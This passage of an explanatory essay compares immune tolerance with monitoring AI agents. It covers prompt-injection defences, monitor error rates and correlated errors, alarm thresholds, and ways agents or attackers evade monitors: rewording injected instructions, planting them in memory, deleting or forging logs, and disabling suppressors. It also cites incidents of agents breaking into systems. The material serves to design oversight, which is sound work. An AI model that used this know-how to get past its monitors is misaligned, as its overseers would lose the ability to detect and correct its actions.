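Autoimmune disease is common. In *Incidence, prevalence, and co-occurrence of autoimmune disorders over time*, Conrad, Misra and colleagues (2023) searched the health records of 22 million people in the UK for 19 autoimmune diseases and found that these diseases affected 10.2% of the population (13.1% of women and 7.4% of men). Studies that counted other sets of diseases found similar rates. *Tissue-specific clustering of genetic correlations across autoimmune diseases* gives 11.2% for a Swedish group of 6.3 million people, and *Sex-specific and regional differences in the prevalence of diagnosed autoimmune diseases* gives 8.6% for people with public health insurance in Germany in 2022.

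These percentages are shares of people, so they can't be compared with a monitor's false positive rate, which is measured per decision. A person's T cells check healthy cells an enormous number of times over a lifetime, and a single self-sustaining failure can make that person ill. The body's error rate per check must therefore be far below 1%.

The prevalence of autoimmune disease alone doesn't prove that it is a side effect of good protection against infection. The average age at diagnosis in the UK study was 54, when most people have already had their children, so natural selection may have done little to prevent the later cases. Conrad and colleagues also found differences between seasons, regions and income groups, which suggest that the environment contributes.

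Cancer drugs called checkpoint inhibitors provide better evidence of a trade-off, because they change how readily T cells attack. CTLA-4 and PD-1 are proteins that act as brakes on T cells, which can benefit tumours. Drugs that block these brakes help T cells attack the tumour, but the T cells may then attack healthy organs too. In randomised trials collected in *The clinical characteristics, mechanism and management of immune checkpoint inhibitor-related arthritis*, severe immune side effects occurred in 14% of patients whose drug blocked PD-1 or its partner molecule PD-L1, 34% of those whose drug blocked CTLA-4, and 55% of those given a combination.

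*Cancer and treatment specific incidence rates of immune-related adverse events* (Jayathilaka, Mian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 293 studies, most from outside clinical trials. On average, 40% of patients had some immune side effect, though this ranged from 3.5% to 84% between studies, and about 20% had a severe one. About 0.3% to 1.3% of treated patients die of these side effects.

Patients who have immune side effects also tend to respond better against the tumour, as one would expect if releasing the brakes on the immune system increases both. But part of this link may arise because patients who respond well live longer and often stay on the drug longer, which leaves more time for side effects to appear.

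Doctors accept these risks because advanced cancer is usually fatal, so missing a tumour cell does far more harm than it would in a healthy person. The alternatives are harmful too. *Efficacy and safety of CTLA-4, PD-1 and LAG-3 immune checkpoint inhibitors* found that a single checkpoint drug caused about as many severe side effects of all kinds as older treatments did, though these side effects were about twice as common in melanoma patients who took two checkpoint drugs as in those who took one.

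Where the drug releases the brakes also matters. Jayathilaka and colleagues report that drugs against CTLA-4 act in the organs where immune responses begin, whereas drugs against PD-1 are thought to act mainly around the tumour, which may be why the PD-1 drugs cause fewer side effects. An operator who suspects one agent or one kind of action can likewise lower the threshold only for that agent or action.

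### Defences that block too much

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much useful work agents lose when they run with defences against prompt injection. Earlier tests tended to hide this loss. In AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, only 6 of 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, and outside content rarely contains helpful instructions. A defence can therefore do well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its first plan or making it ignore every outside instruction.

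Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that can't be done that way. Each requires the agent to revise its plan and follow at least one helpful outside instruction, such as a checkout page's request to log in. They paired the tasks with 28 attacks to make 560 test cases. The table gives their results for agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, in per cent.

| Defence | Method | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed |
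|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53 | 56 | 38 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 63 | 56 | 31 |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside content as untrusted | 55 | 52 | 28 |
| ProtectAI | Filters outside content with a classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| PIGuard | Filters outside content with a classifier | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| PromptGuard2 | Filters outside content with a classifier | 60 | 21 | 27 |
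| Tool Filter | Chooses the permitted tools at the start | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the task | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks departures from the plan | 30 | 27 | 1 |

The defences that stopped nearly all attacks also stopped much or nearly all of the agents' legitimate work. ProtectAI and PIGuard flagged helpful instructions as attacks. Tool Filter removed tools that seemed unnecessary at the start but became essential later. Some of the low attack success rates are therefore misleading, because an agent that can do very little can't carry out many of an attacker's instructions either.

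PromptGuard2 shows how a disruptive response makes errors worse. It did little damage when there was no attack, but when it detected one, it discarded the entire tool result, including information the agent needed, and the share of completed tasks fell from 60% to 21%.

The tenth defence, Meta SecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injected instructions. It completed 53% of tasks under attack, and 9% of attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues consider it the most practical of the ten. Spotlighting did better on another model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, where it reduced successful attacks from 12% to 4% and the agent still completed almost as much work. So the trade-off depends on the model as well as the defence.

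CaMeL's zeros may partly reflect how the researchers set it up. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on these tasks because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tasks. Li and colleagues also told all agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which rules out one of the easiest responses to a doubtful action. They used a standard attack that is weak against the newest models, so the attack figures are a poor guide to current risk. The loss of work is stronger evidence, since it was severe for several defences even without an attack.

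### Error rates in daily use

Classifiers in commercial use can have much lower false positive rates. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier decides whether risky actions may go ahead without the user's approval. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a fast first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees. A slower second check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases.

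With the earlier figures of a million actions a day, 10 of them harmful, blocking everything the first check flags would catch about one more harmful action a day than the full process. It would also block 81,000 more harmless ones. That would be worthwhile only if a missed harmful action did about 78,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

A wrongful block in auto mode causes little disruption, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. The agent stops and waits for a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic also varies the checks according to the possible damage. Reading files needs no check. Neither does editing files within the project, because version control lets the user review the changes. But the classifier should never approve sending secrets to an outside service.

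Moving the threshold would not fix every error. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of changes, for example, has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Published error rates also depend heavily on the test cases. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which auto mode blocked 20% of harmless actions and missed 81% of harmful ones. Yet 27 of the 49 blocks were correct, because more than half of the actions in the test were harmful. If only 10 in a million actions were harmful, about one block in 480 would be correct, even with Anthropic's much better error rates.

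Frequent alarms can also make people worse at judging them, an effect that Nesse's rule leaves out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one such request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. Still, the decline suggests that lowering a threshold can reduce detection if people have to judge the extra alarms. If a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions but reviewers recognise only 5% of those it flags, 4.5% of harmful actions are caught.

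AI companies reduce the number of alarms before people see them. According to a discussion of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report (ai.rud.is, 2026), a second filter leaves Anthropic's researchers about 50 agent trajectories a week to read. OpenAI's roughly 1,000 moderate alerts in five months also work out to about 50 a week. The match may be a coincidence, or the number of cases people can read carefully may influence the threshold as much as the harm from a missed case does.

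After a serious incident, a company may accept far more alarms. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. One person reading a transcript per minute would need more than 70 working years to finish, so Anthropic used its own models to help examine them. A 1.9% flag rate can be reasonable for a single investigation when software does most of the reading, but it would overwhelm people who had to read every alert.

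A high threshold also makes misses hard to measure. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen trajectories that raised no alarm and find no misbehaviour, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. Among 10 million trajectories, there could still be up to about 30,000 missed cases. Staff can measure detection far more efficiently by planting known misbehaviour, but only for the kinds they have thought to plant.

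## Confirming an alarm and choosing a response

The self-reactive T cells that survive the thymus rarely cause disease, because recognition alone does not start an attack. A T cell also needs a second signal, it probably needs other T cells to respond alongside it, and regulatory T cells can suppress it. A monitor of AI agents can likewise require more evidence for more disruptive responses, but this helps only if the pieces of evidence are not wrong for the same reason.

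### The second signal

A T cell receives its first signal when its receptor binds a fragment displayed by an antigen-presenting cell. The second signal, called co-stimulation, comes from other proteins on the same cell. When the presenting cell detects germs or damage, it puts more B7 proteins on its surface, which the T cell can bind with its own CD28 protein. A naive T cell normally needs both signals before it multiplies and becomes able to attack.

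The first signal, the fragment, identifies a target, and the second, B7, indicates that something is wrong nearby. In healthy tissue, a self-reactive T cell usually gets the first signal without the second. *Towards a quantitative theory of tolerance* (Mora and Walczak, 2023) explains that weak stimulation, or stimulation without the second signal, can make a T cell anergic, meaning it loses much of its ability to multiply.

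Co-stimulation does not give complete protection, because a presenting cell at the site of an infection displays self fragments as well as the germ's, so it can give both signals to a self-reactive T cell. In *CD8+ T cell self-tolerance permits responsiveness but limits tissue damage*, Truckenbrod, Burrack and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when self-reactive cells get both signals. They vaccinated mice with a fragment of Trp2, a protein in pigment cells, together with two substances that activate the immune system. Some mice were normal, and others lacked Trp2, which made the fragment foreign to them.

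The normal mice began with only slightly fewer matching T cells than the mice without Trp2. Within a week, the normal mice's self-reactive cells multiplied more than 1,000-fold, compared with about 4,000-fold for the matching cells in the other group. But after transfer into new hosts, the cells from normal mice were much less able to cause vitiligo, a loss of skin pigment. They also multiplied poorly in hosts without Trp2, so the limit was in the cells themselves.

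The intrusion detection system Slips applies the two-signal idea to computer networks. One strong signal is enough for a brief, mild response, such as slowing a connection. A disruptive response needs at least two independent confirmations, typically a trace of a known attack technique and a sign of damage or abnormal behaviour. According to the design documents, two signals derived from the same data count as one.

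Two signals also help little if nobody combines them. OpenAI had a security alert and an outage before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and a rule that combined the two could have stopped the tests a week before the break-in.

### How many T cells must agree

Butler, Kardar and Chakraborty (2013), in *Quorum sensing allows T cells to discriminate between self and nonself*, proposed that T cells decide collectively. Levine (2014), in a commentary on their model, shows why individual decisions would be dangerous. If a single matching T cell could start an attack, the chance of avoiding autoimmunity would be

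(1 − xp)^(TN) ≈ e^(−xpTN)

Here p is the chance that a T cell reacts to a fragment, x is the share of self fragments that it did not meet in the thymus, T is the number of different T cell receptors, and N is the number of self fragments. With reasonable estimates for these values, only about 1 person in 10,000 would avoid autoimmune disease.

The proposed solution is a quorum, a minimum number of cells that must react before a response starts. Activated T cells release interleukin-2 (IL-2), a chemical messenger they need to multiply. A few activated cells release too little to sustain a response, but a larger group can raise the concentration high enough. As Mora and Walczak describe the model, the best quorum is about 40 cells, because 10 to 30 T cells typically recognise a self fragment and 50 to 100 recognise a foreign one. The thymus then only has to keep the number of T cells matching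 each self fragment below the quorum.

The estimate of about 30 cells that immunologists often cite comes from an experiment on how T cells become precursors of memory cells. In *Induction of CD4 T cell memory by local cellular collectivity*, Polonsky, Rimer and colleagues put mouse T cells into wells 80 micrometres wide, with beads that supplied both activating signals. Over the next four days, wells that started with one or two cells produced few memory precursors, while in wells that started with more than seven, most cells became precursors. The change depended on how many cells were in the well at the time, and became much more likely above about 30.

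So 30 is a threshold for forming memory. The starting number of cells did not affect how fast they multiplied, as it would if starting an attack required a quorum. The beads may have stimulated the cells too strongly to reveal such a threshold. Zenke, Palm and colleagues (2020) provide more direct support. They found that activated CD8 T cells sustain or curtail their own multiplication depending on how crowded they are.

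There is also indirect evidence that groups of T cells carry information that individual cells lack. In *Quantifying changes in the T cell receptor repertoire during thymic development*, Camaglia, Ryvkin and colleagues (2023) compared receptors from mature mouse T cells with receptors from cells dying in the thymus. They could not reliably tell which group a single receptor chain came from, but when they combined their predictions for 30 chains from the same group, they scored above 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

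The model's weak point is that some fragments match far more T cells than others. Mora and Walczak imagine a self fragment that matches 200 T cells before screening. If the thymus deletes half of them, 100 remain, as many as for an ordinary foreign fragment. A foreign molecule that resembles a self molecule can also bring in the missing cells. *What Determines the Class of Immunity an Antigen Induces* describes experiments in which rabbits injected with a turkey thyroid protein made antibodies that also bound the rabbits' own version of the protein.

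### A quorum of monitors

The same arithmetic can be applied to monitors. Suppose ten independent monitors examine every action, each with a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 60%. If q is the chance that one monitor raises an alarm, the chance that at least k of them do is

P(at least k alarms) = Σ C(10, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(10 − i), summed from i = k to 10

C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose i monitors out of ten. Setting q to 1% gives the group's false positive rate, and setting it to 60% gives the group's detection rate. The last column uses the earlier example of a million actions a day, 10 of them harmful.

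| Alarms required | Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 99.99% | about 96,000 a day |
| 2 | 0.43% | 99.8% | about 4,300 a day |
| 3 | 0.011% | 98.8% | about 114 a day |
| 4 | 0.0002% | 94.5% | about 2 a day |
| 5 | 0.000002% | 83.4% | about 1 every 40 days |

One of these monitors alone would raise 10,000 false alarms a day and miss four of the ten harmful actions. Requiring three alarms reduces both kinds of error. But if all ten monitors always make the same mistakes, they are no better than one.

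Even a small overlap in the monitors' errors makes a quorum much less reliable. Suppose one harmless action in 1,000 triggers all ten monitors, while each monitor's overall false positive rate is still 1%. With a quorum of three, false alarms rise from 114 a day to more than 1,000. Most of them would be unanimous, so complete agreement would usually indicate a shared mistake. If all ten monitors miss the same fifth of harmful actions, they cannot detect more than 80%.

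### How often AI models make the same mistakes

AI models share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If the models' errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one of the 1,000 items, but they were all wrong on 51. Kohli converts such overlap into an effective number of independent judges:

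effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. With nine judges and a ρ of 0.39, the effective number of judges is about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was correct 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was correct 71.8% of the time. Items that people also disagreed about explained only a small part of the shortfall.

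Using better models does not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested recent GPT, Claude and Grok models on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company.

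Mixing strong and weak models helped more. The errors of frontier models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the GPT, Claude and Grok models reached 93.3% on their own, so independent judges are useful only if they are also accurate enough.

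A majority vote can discard the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. This is a reason to let a minority of monitors trigger a mild response, such as a human check.

These tests used questions with set answers, and models' errors may overlap more or less when they read agents' logs. An operator can measure this overlap by giving all the monitors the same logs, some containing known misconduct, and counting how often multiple monitors are wrong about the same log.

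### Monitors that share the agent's model

Many coding agents check their own work, so the monitor and the agent are the same model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that ten models tended to judge an action more favourably when it appeared in the conversation as their own. The paper scored how well a model's ratings separated correct code changes from incorrect ones, again on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.99 when the model rated the code in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when it rated its own code in the next turn, and 0.89 when it did so in the same response.

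The bias was strongest for bad work. In one setting, it made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed a prompt injection. Letting the model reason for longer did not reliably reduce the bias. Telling a model that it had written the code did not cause the bias, so the main problem is judging an action within the conversation that produced it. Developers can miss the bias if they test a monitor only on examples written by other models or by people, where it is weaker or absent.

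Starting a fresh conversation is therefore an easy improvement, but it cannot remove blind spots that come from shared training. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model in the same way, changing only the random starting point. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for pairs of different models.

Using several monitors may help more if they see different evidence than if they differ only in name. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested programs that AI models had written to play the video game Seaquest. The checks the models built into these programs raised an alarm in 48% of failing cases and 23% of working ones. When the same models were asked to write a separate monitor, it raised an alarm in 75% of failing cases and 8% of working ones.

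A general-purpose monitor in the same study did even better by using two kinds of evidence. Measures of success alone missed 35% of failures, and statistics on the structure of the program's behaviour missed 6%. Together they missed 3%, close to the 2% expected if their misses were independent. For an AI agent, one monitor could read the agent's commands, another check provenance labels and a third measure the data leaving the network.

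### Regulatory T cells

The body also has regulatory T cells, which restrain other immune cells. Shimon Sakaguchi identified them in mice in 1995. In 2001 Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell traced a fatal disease in a strain of mice to a gene they named Foxp3, and showed that defects in the human version, FOXP3, cause a disease called IPEX. Sakaguchi and others then found that the gene controls the development of regulatory T cells. Brunkow, Ramsdell and Sakaguchi won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for these discoveries.

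IPEX mainly affects boys, because the gene is on the X chromosome. It often begins in the first months of life with severe diarrhoea, eczema and type 1 diabetes, and many patients die in childhood without treatment such as a stem cell transplant. Deleting self-reactive T cells in the thymus and requiring a second signal are evidently not enough to protect them.

Regulatory T cells restrain other T cells partly by consuming the messenger IL-2, which they do not produce themselves, according to MIT's lecture slides *Quorum sensing (Peripheral tolerance)*. A few activated T cells can therefore lose the IL-2 they need, while a large group may produce more than the regulatory cells can consume. More regulatory cells thus raise the quorum, the number of T cells that have to react before a response can grow.

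Furusawa and Yamaguchi (2016), in *Robust and Accurate Discrimination of Self/Non-Self Antigen Presentations*, simulated how this restraint could separate self from foreign even when individual T cells do so poorly. In their model, T cells divide only while attached to a presenting cell, and the chance of dividing is

D = α / (1 + βR)

Here R is the number of regulatory T cells attached to presenting cells, α is the basic rate of division and β is the strength of suppression. Regulatory T cells bind self fragments slightly better than foreign ones. When a foreign fragment becomes common, R falls and every T cell divides more easily. The T cells that bind the foreign fragment best then outgrow the rest. If a self fragment becomes common instead, R rises and the number of ordinary T cells hardly changes.

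In the simulation, the response rose sharply once about 10% of presenting cells displayed the foreign fragment. Without regulatory cells, self and foreign were much harder to separate. But when regulatory cells favoured self too strongly, they suppressed useful responses as well. Several of the model's assumptions have little experimental data behind them. Sodi and colleagues think quorums and regulatory T cells both contribute to tolerance, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

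Harmless material can also inhibit an immune response. According to *Learning the principles of T cell antigen discernment* (2025), fragments of the body's own proteins activate negative feedback inside T cells, so the response depends on the balance between activating and inhibiting signals. A monitor can likewise count evidence in an agent's favour, such as a record that the user approved the exact action. It should give much less weight to a general statement that the agent is trustworthy.

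### Matching the response to the evidence

The body can respond in degrees. Anergy makes a T cell unresponsive without killing it. Other responses stay local. In Polonsky and colleagues' experiment, cells in neighbouring wells behaved differently even though they shared the same liquid, because the signals between cells acted over short distances. A monitor can copy this by restricting one agent, or one kind of action, while other work continues.

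Anergy has a less direct counterpart, because it acts on the detector instead of the target. An operator could mute a rule that keeps raising unconfirmed alarms. But an unconfirmed alarm may be correct, so a person should check some of them before muting the rule.

The main responses to an alarm about an agent are to ask a person, restrict one action, pause the agent or stop it. In the example of ten independent monitors, an action that triggers exactly three alarms has a 0.4% chance of being harmful. With four alarms the chance is 36%, and with five it is 99%. So the operator could respond more strongly when more monitors raise an alarm, as long as they have checked that the monitors' errors are close to independent.

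The stronger of two responses is worthwhile when

p > extra cost / extra harm prevented

where p is the chance that the alarm is real. Suppose that a harmful action would cost $50,000. Blocking the action costs $5 and prevents 80% of the harm, because the agent might do some of the damage another way. Pausing the agent costs $200 and prevents all of it. Pausing costs $195 more and prevents another $10,000 of harm, so it is the better choice when p is above about 2%. With these figures, the monitor should block an action that triggers three alarms and pause the agent after four.

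| Response | What it does | When to use it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Holds one action until a person decides | One alarm about an action that matters | The person approves or refuses that action |
| Restrict | Blocks one kind of action, such as sending files outside the company | Repeated or independent alarms about that kind of action | A reviewer clears it, or the task ends |
| Pause | Freezes the agent and saves its work | Strong evidence of misconduct, or signs of damage with an unclear cause | A reviewer restarts or stops the agent by a set deadline |
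| Stop | Ends the run and withdraws its access | Confirmed misconduct, or possible harm too serious to risk | Access returns only after someone has found and fixed the cause |

Asking a person is the mildest response only if people can give each request proper attention. Pausing the agent can also be unsafe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable, so the software needs safe stopping points.

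### Ending a response

An immune response normally shrinks after the infection clears. Activated T cells need a minimum amount of IL-2 to multiply, but *Quorum Sensing by Monocyte-Derived Populations* reports that too much of it kills them, which limits their density. T cells also remove the fragments they recognise from presenting cells, which helps stop more T cells from joining the response.

These controls work less well when the target never goes away. Mora and Walczak note that a large and growing share of a person's T cells is devoted to cytomegalovirus, which stays in the body for life, often without symptoms. Autoimmune diseases persist for a similar reason. A response therefore needs a way to end even if its target remains.

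A monitor's responses accumulate if they have no end condition. If each of the 114 daily false alarms in the example permanently removed a permission, agents would lose more than 41,000 permissions by mistake in a year. With restrictions that expired after a day, about 114 mistaken ones would be in force at any time. The Slips documents treat a long escalation without fresh evidence as a fault and compare it to chronic inflammation.

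Mild restrictions based on weak evidence can expire automatically. After a serious alarm, the response should end only when someone has found the cause. OpenAI repaired the outage its agents had caused and resumed testing, but the behaviour that led to the outage had not stopped.

### Actions that nobody can undo

The body can wait more than a week for a first T cell response because it can usually replace the cells it loses in the meantime. An agent, however, can do all its damage in a single action, such as publishing private records or deleting the only copy of a file.

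The monitoring system should therefore hold an irreversible action while it gathers more evidence. In the example, an alarm from any one of the ten monitors would be enough to hold it. If agents attempted 200 harmless irreversible actions a day, about 19 would need a human check, which is manageable. A harmful action would pass all ten monitors about once in 10,000 attempts if their errors were independent, but once in five if they shared the blind spot described earlier. For the most damaging actions, it is safer to require explicit approval even when no monitor raises an alarm.

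Anything that can suppress an alarm needs protection too. Many tumours attract regulatory T cells, which suppress the immune attack on them. An agent monitor has its own suppressors, such as lists of permitted behaviour, maintenance periods when alarms are off, and filters that dismiss alerts before a person sees them. A mistake in one of these, or someone gaining control of it, can disable several good detectors at once.

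The Slips documents recommend making every exception explicit and auditable, and continuing to record activity that the system no longer blocks. They also treat missing logs or a sensor that suddenly stops reporting as a possible sign of danger. For AI agents, suppression rules should be narrow, expire automatically and be stored where the agent cannot change them. People should also review a random sample of dismissed alarms, because a lack of alarms can mean either that nothing is wrong or that the suppressor is faulty.

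## When the target evades or imitates

A monitor may also be quiet because its target has changed and the detectors no longer react to it. Of the many ways germs escape immune systems, four are useful to compare with AI agents: changing surface molecules, lying dormant, blocking the display of their fragments, and resembling the host.

### Changing surface molecules

*Trypanosoma brucei*, the single-celled parasite that causes African sleeping sickness, lives in the blood, where antibodies can easily reach it. About 10 million copies of one protein cover its surface so densely that antibodies can bind to little else. The parasite has more than 2,000 genes and gene fragments for versions of this protein, but it uses only one at a time. Occasionally a dividing parasite switches to another version, and antibodies against the old version no longer bind to the parasite.

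Even rare switching is enough to keep an infection going. Suppose there are 100 million parasites, and one in 10,000 has recently switched. If antibodies destroy every parasite with the old coat, 10,000 survive. Doubling every six hours, they would number 100 million again in a little over three days, before the body could make many antibodies against the new coats.

Influenza changes its surface through copying errors rather than by switching between stored variants. Koel and colleagues (2013) studied the H3N2 type of the virus from 1968 to 2003 and found that changes at only seven positions in its main surface protein caused the major escapes from existing antibodies. But the virus still has to attach to the same sugar on human cells, so the pocket that binds this sugar changes much less than the surface around it.

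An attacker can likewise keep rewording a planted instruction, but an attack meant to steal money must still end in a payment. The provenance gates described earlier check that payment.

### Lying dormant

HIV infects CD4 T cells and inserts a copy of its genes into the cell's DNA. In most infected cells the virus then multiplies, but some cells become resting memory cells and stop making viral proteins. These resting cells have no viral fragments to display, so T cells can't distinguish them from healthy cells. Antiviral drugs don't remove them either, because the drugs only block steps the virus needs to multiply.

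Siliciano and colleagues (2003) found that this reservoir halves about every 44 months in patients on effective treatment. At that rate, a reservoir of a million cells would take about 73 years to disappear. If a patient stops treatment, the virus usually returns within weeks. One child in Mississippi, treated from shortly after birth, went more than two years without drugs or detectable virus before the virus returned.

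The closest counterpart in an AI agent is a hostile instruction saved in long-term memory. It causes no unusual behaviour until a later task retrieves it, so a monitor that watches only behaviour cannot detect it before then. The instruction may also look harmless, as in Louck's experiments, so limiting what it can authorise is more dependable than trying to detect it. HIV treatment similarly stops the virus from spreading when a dormant cell becomes active.

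### Blocking the display of fragments

Cytomegalovirus, a herpesvirus, keeps making proteins but prevents the infected cell from displaying fragments of them. One viral protein blocks the transporter that carries the fragments to the MHC class I molecules. Another holds finished MHC molecules inside the cell, and two more send them to be destroyed.

Hansen and colleagues (2010) tested how much this matters in rhesus monkeys, which have their own cytomegalovirus. The normal virus can infect a monkey that already carries it, despite the strong T cell response left by the first infection. When the researchers deleted the viral genes that block display, the virus could still infect monkeys that had never had it, but not monkeys that already carried it. It could infect those monkeys too once the researchers removed their CD8 T cells. So blocking display protects the virus specifically from T cells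 that already recognise it.

The body counters this with natural killer cells, which have inhibitory receptors that bind MHC class I molecules and activating receptors that bind molecules typical of infected or stressed cells. Healthy cells have enough MHC class I to inhibit the natural killer cell, but if a cell has lost these molecules, even modest activating signals can get it killed. Immunologists call this missing-self recognition. Kärre and colleagues (1986) demonstrated it with mouse lymphoma (cancer) cells. Small numbers of ordinary lymphoma cells grew into tumours in mice, but the mice rejected the same number of lymphoma cells that had lost their MHC class I molecules.

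A missing marker is informative only where the marker is normally present, and natural killer cells do not attack everything that lacks it. Human red blood cells carry almost no MHC class I, but they also do little to activate natural killer cells, which therefore leave them alone. The experiments on the discontinuity theory also showed that natural killer cells tolerate the absence of MHC class I when they develop among cells without it.

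Cytomegalovirus can also evade natural killer cells. A molecule called HLA-E normally displays fragments of other MHC class I molecules, which indicates that the cell is making them as usual. One viral protein supplies a matching fragment that reaches HLA-E without the blocked transporter. HLA-E then appears on the cell surface and inhibits many natural killer cells, even though the normal display has largely stopped.

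### When a missing record should raise an alarm

Like a T cell, a monitor that reads logs cannot react to what it is not shown. The earlier formula for the share of alarms that are real also works for missing records, with the share of harmful actions that have no record replacing the detection rate and the share of harmless actions that have no record replacing the false positive rate. A missing record is evidence of misconduct whenever harmful actions lack records more often than harmless ones do. To see how strong the evidence is, suppose that in the earlier example of a million actions a day, 10 of them harmful, two of the 10 have no record.

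| Harmless actions without a record | False alarms per day | Real alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 2 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 2 | about 1 in 50 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 2 | about 2 in 3 |

If the monitor detects 90% of the harmful actions that do have records, it finds 7.2 of the 10 on average. Treating missing records as alarms raises this to 9.2. It also means that an attacker or a misbehaving agent that removes a record sets off an alarm instead of guaranteeing that the action goes unnoticed.

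The table also shows that the rule is only practical when logging is reliable. If one in 100 harmless records were missing, staff would learn to ignore the alarms, much as natural killer cells that develop without a marker tolerate its absence. Unreliable logging therefore has to be fixed first. The operator also needs a way to tell when a record should exist. If the gateway that carries out an agent's commands counts 412 of them and the log contains 409, three are missing. The two counts have to come from separate systems, or a single fault could make both wrong in the same way.

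Natural killer cells combine a missing marker with signs of stress, and a monitor can similarly combine a missing record with other signs of trouble. A single record lost during a known network failure may need only a note, but one lost just before an agent asks to send files outside the company is a good reason to pause the agent. The software should block any action that can't be undone until there is confirmation that the log has stored its record.

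Forged records remain a danger, as the trick with HLA-E suggests. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, recommends treating everything an agent produces, including its reasoning, as untrusted input, and protecting the systems that record and display it as critical security infrastructure. Rein also notes that the agents in recent incidents left a lot of evidence in their reasoning and logs. This made the incidents easier to detect and investigate, but operators can't rely on future agents to leave as much evidence.

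### Resembling the host

Some germs have surfaces that resemble the body's own molecules. The bacterium that causes strep throat often has a capsule of hyaluronic acid, which is also found throughout human connective tissue, and antibodies rarely form against it. If the immune system does respond to a molecule that resembles one of the body's own, the response may harm the body, a process called molecular mimicry.

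The best-known recent evidence concerns multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the insulation around nerve fibres. Bjornevik and colleagues (2022) investigated whether it follows infection with Epstein-Barr virus, a herpesvirus. About 95% of adults carry the virus, so the researchers needed a very large group to find people without it. They used blood samples from more than 10 million members of the US military, 955 of whom developed multiple sclerosis during their service.

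Of these patients, 801 had enough samples to tell whether infection came first. Only 35 had no sign of the virus in their first sample, and 34 of them caught it before the disease began. In a comparison group of people without the disease, 107 were uninfected at first, and only 57% of them caught the virus over a similar period. Infection raised the risk of multiple sclerosis about 32-fold. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 4 to 245) because so few people were uninfected at the start.

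Two other findings make other explanations for the link less likely. Infection with cytomegalovirus, which also spreads through saliva, did not raise the risk. A protein that leaks from damaged nerve cells increased in the patients' blood only after they caught Epstein-Barr virus, so the infection probably came before the earliest nerve damage.

Lanz and colleagues (2022) found a possible mechanism. From the fluid around patients' brains and spinal cords, they isolated an antibody that binds both to EBNA1, a protein of the virus, and to GlialCAM, a protein made by cells that support nerve cells. About 20% to 25% of patients had antibodies against GlialCAM. When the team immunised mice with the matching piece of EBNA1, a disease similar to multiple sclerosis worsened.

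The virus is not enough to cause multiple sclerosis, since most people who carry it never get the disease. Mimicry may explain only some cases, because most patients did not have the GlialCAM antibodies. There is no evidence that resembling GlialCAM helps the virus hide, so the similarity may be an accident that is dangerous for the host.

A resemblance, whether deliberate or accidental, can cause two opposite errors in a monitor. Suppose an attacker sends an agent a fake invoice almost identical to a regular supplier's. The monitor may miss it. But if the operator then writes a detector based on the fake, the detector may block the supplier's real invoices, disrupting the company's work even though no money was lost. An attacker could aim for that result from the start.

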